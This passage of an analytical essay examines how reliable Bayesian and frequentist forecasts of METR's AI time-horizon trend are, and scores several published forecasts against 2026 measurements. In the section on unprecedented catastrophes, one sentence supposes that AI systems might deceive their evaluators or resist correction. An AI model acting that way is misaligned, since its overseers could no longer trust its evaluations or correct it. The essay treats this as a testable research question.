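With ten systems, the posterior mean is 2.33 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 157 days, compared with 151 under a flat prior. With five systems, the prior had moved the estimate to 169 days. The exact calculation, which treats the noise level as unknown, gives 182 days with five systems and about 159 with ten, so treating the noise as known also makes little difference once there are ten systems.

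Later release dates account for much of this gain. Adding five systems with the same release dates as the first five would lower the prior's weight only to 25%, and adding five released on the same day as Claude Opus 4.5 would lower it only to 32%. If developers release systems at a steady rate, *S* grows with the cube of the period covered, because a longer period includes more systems and spreads their release dates further apart.

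### More attempts, more tasks or more systems

Benchmark data can also grow without adding any systems, but extra attempts and tasks do less for the trend.

METR tested five AI systems on the same tasks with its old and new evaluation software. Each system's two horizons differed by between 5% and 35%, and the typical difference was 0.36 doublings. If the noise in each horizon was equal and independent, it was about 0.26 doublings, which would account for about half the variance of the scatter around the five-system line. If METR repeated every task until this noise disappeared, the prior would still have about a quarter of the weight. The prior's weight would probably be higher than that, because two of the systems scored significantly better with the old software, so part of the difference was not noise.

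More tasks make each horizon estimate more precise, but new tasks can also change what METR is measuring. In the January 2026 suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify slightly changing the quantity it estimates, but the theorem assumes that this quantity stays fixed. If every new suite has its own underlying growth rate, estimates from successive suites may not converge.

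The number of parameters in Moss's statistical model also grows with every new task or system. *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) shows that credible sets based on the posterior's spread then need a stricter condition. The square of an error term, multiplied by the number of parameters, must stay small. A large table of task results can therefore contain much less information about the growth rate than its size suggests.

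Only measurements of systems released over a longer period add much information about the trend, and these accumulate slowly. METR says that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a system some time after its release or not at all.

### The top of METR's task suite

If growth stays on the five-system line, four of the five extra systems will have horizons above 16 hours, and the last will reach about 240 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite take people 16 hours or longer. METR already called that suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*, so the much longer tasks in its November update matter for estimating the trend as well as the horizons of individual systems.

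If a system passes all five of those tasks, the classical 95% lower limit for its success rate on such tasks is 55%, and the Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is 61%. If it passes 50 out of 50, both limits are 94%. The two approaches then agree about the success rate, but the results put no upper limit on the horizon. A system with a 200-hour horizon and one with a 2,000-hour horizon would both pass nearly everything, so the data can't distinguish them, and the theorem's second condition fails. A Bayesian estimate of the horizon would depend on the prior, and a frequentist estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the success curve.

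*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that the original suite also had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that frontier systems passed through that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours. There were only six of these, mostly cybersecurity exercises, according to the post. A developer could therefore raise a model's estimated horizon substantially by training it on a few kinds of task, perhaps without intending to.

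The post also argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A commenter tested this by estimating horizons from nearby tasks only, without assuming a logistic curve, and found wider intervals but a similar overall trend. A METR employee got an exponential trend even from a deliberately crude straight-line fit. He attributes the trend to the tasks being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale while AI systems' overall scores rise at a steady rate.

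These replies answer the objection to the logistic curve but not the concern about training, which that employee's critic considers the more serious risk. If developers concentrate on the skills that METR tests, more results on those tasks will give a more precise growth rate for those skills, but both approaches will give equally overconfident forecasts about work in general.

### When the curve is wrong

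Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the theorem has a counterpart for statistical models that are wrong. The posterior concentrates on the parameter value *θ*\* that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. This value predicts new data best on average, as measured by log probability. The maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the same value. For a straight trend line with normal errors, *θ*\* gives the least-squares line through the true curve.

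If the true trend is not a straight line, the straight line that fits best depends on which dates the data cover. Suppose frontier systems are released at a steady rate, and their time horizons grow by 1.76 doublings a year for five years, then permanently by 4.12 doublings a year, roughly METR's rate since 2024. A single straight line fitted to log horizons after seven years gives a doubling time of 164 days. The estimate falls to 124 days after ten years and 97 days after twenty, while the true doubling time has been 89 days since the fifth year. Adding more systems from the same period would narrow both the credible and confidence intervals around the wrong doubling time.

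METR's own estimates vary in a similar way with the period they cover:

| Systems released since | Doubling time | Doublings a year | One-month horizon, extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 1.86 | Late July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.79 | Early September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.12 | Early February 2027 |

If one straight line described the whole period, all three rows would have the same estimated slope. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2019 is 162 to 223 days on the old suite, which doesn't overlap the 107 to 161 days since 2023. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, because the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite. A Bayesian with a flat prior and a frequentist would still give nearly the same answer within any one row, but the choice of row moves the date by almost 18 months.

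The longest window has the most data but includes growth from before the apparent bend, and the shortest has the fewest systems. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 release, argues, as Hilton does, that the boost from reinforcement learning is temporary, and predicts a return to a seven-month doubling time by 2027. It also notes that Epoch's capability index began rising faster in early 2024, which makes it less likely that the apparent acceleration is purely an artefact of METR's tasks. A commenter replied that growth in the 80%-success time horizons had already slowed again after o3. The disagreement is about which past period the next few years will resemble, and a longer record can't settle that by itself.

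Misspecification can also make intervals the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the statistical model assumes normal data with a variance of 1, but the true variance is *σ*². The 95% credible interval for the mean has a half-width of 1.96/√*n*, whereas a valid confidence interval needs 1.96*σ*/√*n*. If *σ* is 2, the credible interval contains the true mean in only 67% of samples, however large *n* is. If *σ* is 0.5, the coverage is above 99.9%.

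Something similar could happen with AI systems. METR's January table includes the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, with horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. If every system came in two versions with the same deviation from the trend, and a forecaster counted the two versions as independent, the textbook confidence interval and the flat-prior credible interval would both cover the best-fitting slope only about 83% of the time, however many pairs there were.

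The standard frequentist correction for a misspecified model replaces the usual variance *V*⁻¹/*n* with the "sandwich" *V*⁻¹*JV*⁻¹/*n*, where *V* measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak and *J* measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood there varies between observations. If the model is correct, *V* and *J* are equal and the formula reduces to the usual one. An ordinary posterior doesn't make this correction. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends the result to hierarchical models, such as Moss's, and finds that their credible sets can be too narrow or too wide. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews ways to correct the posterior's spread.

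This repair is of limited use for forecasting because it gives correct coverage only for the slope of the straight line that best approximates the trend. If the growth rate has changed, an interval that contains that slope 95% of the time may still give a badly wrong crossing date.

Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that the posterior can remain confined to a set of several equally good values without converging on any of them. Suppose that one statistical model gives each new frontier system a 75% chance of beating a reference trend, another gives it 25%, and the true chance is 50%. Each release multiplies or divides the odds between the models by three. After 100 releases, there is about a 60% chance that the odds are at least 700 to 1 in favour of one of them, although both are equally wrong. As releases continue, the odds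 will keep switching between favouring one model and favouring the other.

### A date that the data barely constrain

When Moss fitted a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a finite date, the posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior. A simple curve of this kind shows why. Let the growth rate at time *x* be *r* = *k*/(*x*\* − *x*) doublings a year, where *x*\* is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The growth rate itself then rises by *r*/(*x*\* − *x*) each year, so

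time remaining = growth rate / yearly increase in the growth rate

A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast growth is accelerating, and the five systems provide very little evidence about that. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite is again a ratio whose denominator could be zero. At the best estimate of the curvature, that date is about six years after Claude Opus 4.5. At the upper end of the 95% interval it is 2.3 years after, and at zero curvature the horizon never becomes infinite.

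More data would help considerably. The five extra systems would cut the standard error of the curvature term almost sixfold, from 0.27 to 0.046, but only halve that of the slope. If all ten systems fell along a straight line, a forecaster could rule out an infinite horizon arriving less than about nine years after the last release. An infinite horizon 30 years away would remain possible, because its curve would still look almost straight. The probability of such distant dates would therefore still depend on the prior, even if the measurements were good. Four of the five extra systems would also be too capable for the January suite to measure well.

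### Merging opinions and unprecedented events

Forecasters may care more about whether their predictions will agree than about parameters. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who watch the same endless stream of data will come to agree about the entire future path, provided they assign zero probability to the same events (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). The agreement is in total variation, so it covers the probability of every future event at once. The theorem doesn't require independent observations or a fixed number of parameters.

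A forecaster who gives a plateau in AI progress a 1% chance and another who gives it 50% can both expect their predictions to merge. If the first gives it no chance, the theorem no longer guarantees this, which is a good reason to leave some probability on every curve that a sensible opponent might believe. But the theorem doesn't limit how long merging takes, so the two may not agree about a one-time milestone until it has happened.

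*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that data can't bring people to agree about events such as an AI catastrophe. Its main reason is what it calls evidential screening. If a theory that predicts disaster and a theory that predicts safety fit AI history so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so the posterior odds are about the same as the prior odds. The essay adds that the same news can push people in opposite directions. When an AI system finds many unknown software vulnerabilities, one person sees capabilities outrunning control, while another sees a warning that will lead to regulation.

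A commenter objected that the inhabitants of a planet never hit by a meteor could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do. He also argued that everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics bears on AI risk, because people defend their views with claims about those subjects. The essay's author replied that people disagree about the mechanism for AI, unlike the physics of meteors, and that even a huge amount of evidence is useless if it doesn't distinguish between the theories.

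The reply is right about what evidence has to do, but the essay mostly assumes that existing evidence fails to do it. Rival theories of AI risk can differ over whether systems deceive their evaluators or resist correction, and researchers can test both before any catastrophe. The essay claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors, which is wrong if the theories imply different annual risks. With annual risks of 5% and 0.1%, a century without disaster favours the lower risk by about 150 to 1. Five safe years favour it by only 1.3 to 1, so the essay's case is stronger over the period in which people have to make decisions.

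The essay's strongest result, permanent disagreement, is also in tension with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions. The essay's ideal reasoners use different description languages, but a translation between the languages has finite length, so neither reasoner gives zero weight to a hypothesis that the other takes seriously. On that assumption, their predictions should eventually merge. According to a footnote, the permanent disagreement result applies to the limiting case in which each side treats the other's mechanism as impossible.

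Some writers would give up single probabilities for unprecedented events. A participant in the exchange *arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* proposes probability ranges that widen gradually the less an event resembles anything before it. The counter-argument there is that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented questions, though that success is weak evidence of how precise a forecast of AGI can be. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also recommends tools other than probabilities, because empirical evidence about AI catastrophes is so scarce.

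The screening argument is weaker for capability milestones. A finite test can check whether a model has reached a one-month time horizon, and every new measurement is evidence about when that will happen. An automated coder is an intermediate case, because the time horizon it requires is uncertain.

The essay's remedy suits that case well: rivals agree in advance on an observable precursor and on the direction in which it should shift each side's views. For example, Hilton and the AI Futures Project could agree on what doubling times between one week and one month of human work would count as evidence for superexponential growth.

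### The growth rate, next year's score and a distant milestone

Additional data brings two forecasters closer together on some questions than on others. The table compares a flat prior with the prior based on the older trend, assuming a straight line throughout.

| Forecast | Gap between the two priors with five systems | Gap with ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 18 days | 6 days |
| Trend one year after the newest system | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.2 |
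| Date of a one-month horizon | More than 4 months | 4 weeks |
| Date of a 125-year horizon | 11 months | 3 months |

The two forecasters soon agree closely on the past growth rate. The prior hardly affects the forecast of next year's score, even with five systems, because the 95% prediction interval for a new system extends by a factor of 2.9 in each direction. With ten systems it would still extend by a factor of two, so one new score is weak evidence about which forecaster was right.

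For the 125-year horizon, the shape of the curve matters more than the prior on the growth rate. Moss's linear and quadratic curves differ by 31 months on that date, ten times the remaining gap between the priors. Ten systems would narrow the range of plausible curves without settling the date. Even if they fell along a straight line, the 95% interval for the curvature would include both a curve that reaches 125 years about 14 months before the line does and one that peaks at a horizon of about 30 years and never gets there. Frequentists and Bayesians would both still have to decide whether to trust a quadratic curve so far beyond the data.

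## How the forecasts have fared

By late 2026, some published forecasts of AI progress were old enough to compare with results. Forecasts of measured time horizons are the best test because they resolve within months, while forecasting a milestone date gives each forecaster only one result, perhaps years later.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest test of interval forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. A forecaster's 95% intervals should contain about 19 outcomes in 20. But useless forecasts can also pass this test. Someone who gives an infinitely wide range 19 times and an empty range the twentieth time has exactly 95% coverage.

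Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected squared gap is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The expected score is smallest when the reported probability *q* equals the forecaster's actual belief *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 100% worsens it to 0.30.

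For a numerical outcome such as a horizon, the logarithmic score is the log of the probability density the forecast gave the result. It is also proper, and it penalises narrow forecasts heavily when they miss. Another check is the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome falls. Over many forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Bunching near 100 means the forecasts were too low, and bunching at both ends means they were too narrow.

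Hindcasting lets analysts test many forecasts without waiting for new data. They fit a curve to data up to some past date, forecast the later data, and score the forecast. Its weakness is that analysts usually know how the series turned out when they choose the curve and the data.

### Why both schools can accept these tests

Frequentists define a 95% interval by its success rate, so they have a clear reason to check that rate against outcomes. Bayesians need a further reason, because a posterior probability describes what to believe given one set of data. George Box gave one in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Applying Bayes' theorem gives no reason to doubt the model or the prior, because it takes both as given. But together they imply a distribution for the data before they are observed, and if the actual data are very surprising under that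 distribution, the statistician should doubt the model or the prior.

Donald Rubin made a similar argument in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984). Roderick Little's *Calibrated Bayes* (2006) developed the idea, assigning Bayesian methods to inference within a model and frequentist methods to developing and checking the model.

The logarithmic score also follows from Bayesian reasoning. The probability of a series of results is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The Bayes factor between two curves is therefore the product, over all the results, of the ratio of the densities they assigned to each result before it arrived. Very diffuse priors lose such comparisons because their first few forecasts are spread so thinly that they score badly.

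### A hindcast of 53 technologies

AI forecasting "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", as Sarma and colleagues put it, but many older technologies have long cost records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used them to test a simple trend forecast. Their statistical model is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, *μ* is its average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent, as under a unit root. The forecast starts from the latest cost, not from a fitted line, and continues at the average of the last *m* yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the costs in between cancel.

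A forecast *τ* years ahead has two sources of error. The future shocks contribute a variance of *τK*². The estimated drift has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies its error by *τ*, which contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Since *K* is unknown too, Farmer and Lafond measure errors in units of its estimate, and the expected squared error is

[(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)] × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The table gives the square root of this, the typical size of the error.

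| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 that had improved significantly. Using only five yearly changes at a time, they made all 6,391 possible forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years. When they let each shock carry over partly into the next year, with a coefficient of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon.

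The match is less impressive than the number of forecasts, 6,391, suggests. Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to fit those same errors, and separate estimates for each technology averaged only about 0.25. The forecasts overlap heavily, though Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running the same test on simulated data. They also used hindsight that a forecaster at the time could not have had, dropping 13 technologies because the complete records showed no clear improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

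Even so, the hindcast is much better evidence about trend extrapolation than any single chart, and it suggests that short records give poor forecasts. METR's record since 2023 contains about three yearly changes, and with only three the expected squared error is infinite. Measuring more AI systems within those three years would help to estimate the size of the shocks, but if shocks are permanent, it would do almost nothing to improve the estimate of the growth rate.

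In the five-system example, the 95% interval for a system released in November 2026 was 9 to 79 hours, assuming independent errors. If deviations from the trend are permanent, the interval runs from under 2 hours to about 460 hours. The right width is probably between these, because some of the scatter is measurement error and some may last.

### METR's trend after March 2025

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons were doubling about every seven months. The leading system then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the best horizon would have been 3.1 hours in early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes for that model. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic system from April 2026, the trend gives 3.8 hours, but METR estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Both systems arrived about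 14 months ahead of the trend.

The next table adds other forecasts that used only systems released by November 2025. The 131-day and 89-day rows start from Claude Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 293 minutes. The last two forecasts use the five horizons as METR first published them.

| Forecast | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling (systems from 2019 to early 2025) | 3.1 hours | 3.8 hours |
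| 143-day doubling (systems of 2024) | 5.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 131-day doubling (systems since 2023) | 7.2 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 89-day doubling (systems since 2024) | 8.6 hours | 13.9 hours |
| Five systems, straight line | 7.1 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Five systems, quadratic curve | 9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | At least 16 hours |

Every forecast was too low, but most of the misses are within measurement error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." Only the seven-month trend's forecast falls below that interval. For Claude Mythos Preview, the forecasts from both the seven-month trend and the 143-day rate fall below the lower limit.

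METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and its curve fitting in March, so the newer measurements are not fully comparable with those behind the original forecast. The changes are too small to reconcile the results with the seven-month trend. On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 11%. METR's lowest alternative estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves out public tasks and corrects for noise in the human times, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That is still above the seven-month forecast, though slightly below the 143-day one. The same adjustments make little difference to the estimates for systems from early 2025. The results therefore show that growth was faster than one doubling every seven months, but not how much faster.

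Kwa and colleagues gave an early warning that growth might have sped up, having found o3, from April 2025, significantly above the long-run trend (*p* = 0.006). In this case the longest record gave the worst forecast, whereas in Farmer and Lafond's data errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record to 16 years. Long records are better when the growth rate is stable, but forecasters can rarely be sure that it is.

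The miss also affects the forecast of a one-month horizon, which Kwa and colleagues placed between mid-2028 and mid-2031 by extrapolating the long-run trend. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach one month in about April 2028, before that range begins.

The newer estimates of the growth rate have held up better. According to the writer Dror Poleg, METR's results file gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 for data up to April 2026, almost the same as January's estimate of 131 days. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the first systems of 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown.

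### The sigmoid's ceiling

The plateau forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* did worse than any of the exponentials. Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their sigmoid, but an upper limit can be worked out from their other figures. The sigmoid's mean squared error over 15 systems was 27 square minutes, so it misses no system by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 138 minutes on the suite they used, which puts the curve at 158 minutes or less in August 2025, and lower at its inflection in June. Since a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, the ceiling must be below 5 hours 20 minutes and is probably nearer four hours.

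Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last system in their data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. Its interval was very wide, so that result alone proves little. Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger test. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite, and raising the highest possible ceiling by the same proportion gives 8.2 hours, just under the lower limit of METR's interval for Mythos Preview.

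This counts against one curve and against fitting it with minutes as the unit. AI progress could still level off, since a sigmoid with a ceiling of several months would fit all these results. Ge and colleagues' fuller version doesn't flatten until July 2026, so it makes the same underestimate for April as the exponential, and testing its plateau requires later data.

### Other measures of progress

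Ho and colleagues later ran a hindcast on their capability index. They fitted a line to the scores of frontier systems up to September 2024 and extended it for a year. The line predicted scores slightly lower than the actual ones. They chose September 2024 as a hard test because OpenAI's first reasoning system appeared that month.

Growth on a similar index seems to have sped up again. METR studied internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This result is hard to reconcile with a plateau from July, but outsiders can't check it well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may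 have been unusually slow.

The result depends partly on which systems are included. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a chart that puts Claude Mythos Preview close to the existing trend of a broader index. METR's figure includes unreleased systems. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also produced false alarms in 38% of tests on simulated data with no acceleration. If real accelerations were as common as steady growth and the method caught all of them, 28% of its alarms would be false.

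Forecasts of benchmark results can also succeed while forecasts of useful work fail. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. In the same month the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that progress was several months ahead of that scenario, because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Naam compares the scenario with the length of the tasks AI systems complete at work, while thezvi compares it with the speed-up of AI research. A forecaster who doesn't specify the outcome in advance can claim success on one and ignore the other.

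### Expert judgement

Forecasts made by judgement have also been too low so far. In a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR had already recorded 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, almost eight months before the end of the year. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would close the remaining gap of 0.13 doublings in 17 days.

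This comparison is fragile because 80% horizons depend heavily on the fitted curve. Giving all AI systems the same slope raised Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by more than a third. An increase of only 10% would take the May record past 3.4 hours, so a change in METR's method could push the record over that mark even if AI systems didn't improve.

People close to the data did no better on a related question. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, though the low end of its range, 1.3 to 3, matches the high end of Greenblatt's.

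One blogger's forecast has done better so far. Its median for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours. Claude Mythos Preview passed that lower level in spring.

### What a few results can rank

Frequentist and flat-prior Bayesian forecasts that use the same straight line and normal errors have identical predictive distributions. Every scoring rule gives them the same score, so these outcomes cannot show which is better. On the five-system line, Claude Opus 4.6 falls at the 91st percentile of that distribution, and Claude Mythos Preview at the 91st or higher. Both are inside the 95% prediction intervals. But two results out of two falling inside is only 1.4 times as likely if the intervals' true coverage is 95% as if it is 80%, so this is weak evidence about calibration.

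The results can be used to compare priors. A forecaster who combined data from the five systems with an informative prior, based on the older rate of 1.76 doublings a year, expected slower growth than the flat-prior forecast did. If the noise level is treated as known, the flat-prior forecast assigned about five times as much probability density to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as the informative-prior forecast did. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio is 6.5 if its horizon is taken as exactly 16 hours. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 33 to 1 against the informative prior.

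Those odds are too high because the two results are not independent. Both systems come from Anthropic, they appeared two months apart, and METR tested them on the same few long tasks. If those tasks suit Anthropic's systems, both horizons are too high for the same reason. In the extreme case, the second result adds no evidence and the odds stay near 5 to 1. Even those odds count only against a prior centred on an old growth rate with a narrow spread. The results would count little or not at all against a wider prior, or one centred on faster growth.

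Comparisons between curves are just as unstable. When Claude Opus 4.5 was the hidden system, the straight line fitted to the earlier four systems predicted its horizon much better than the quadratic curve. For the next two systems in the table, the quadratic curve was closer. A forecaster who chose whichever curve had predicted the latest system best would have switched from the line to the quadratic within three months.

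Similar methods are also hard to rank in larger tests. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend the fall in costs over time with forecasts from Wright's law, which relates costs to cumulative production. Across many technologies, the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, and Wright's law was only slightly better.

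A rough calculation shows how many AI systems such a comparison would need. The flat-prior and informative forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 0.28 doublings, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the flat-prior forecast is right, each independent result should on average add 0.22 to its lead in logarithmic score. Odds of 100 to 1 require a lead of 4.6, or about 20 results. Correlation raises that number quickly. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.5, then *n* systems carry as much information about the average error as

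*n* / [1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)]

independent ones. For 20 systems that is 1.9, and it never exceeds 2. Testing more systems from the same year on the same tasks would therefore do little to rank the forecasts, and results from other task suites, developers and years would do much more.
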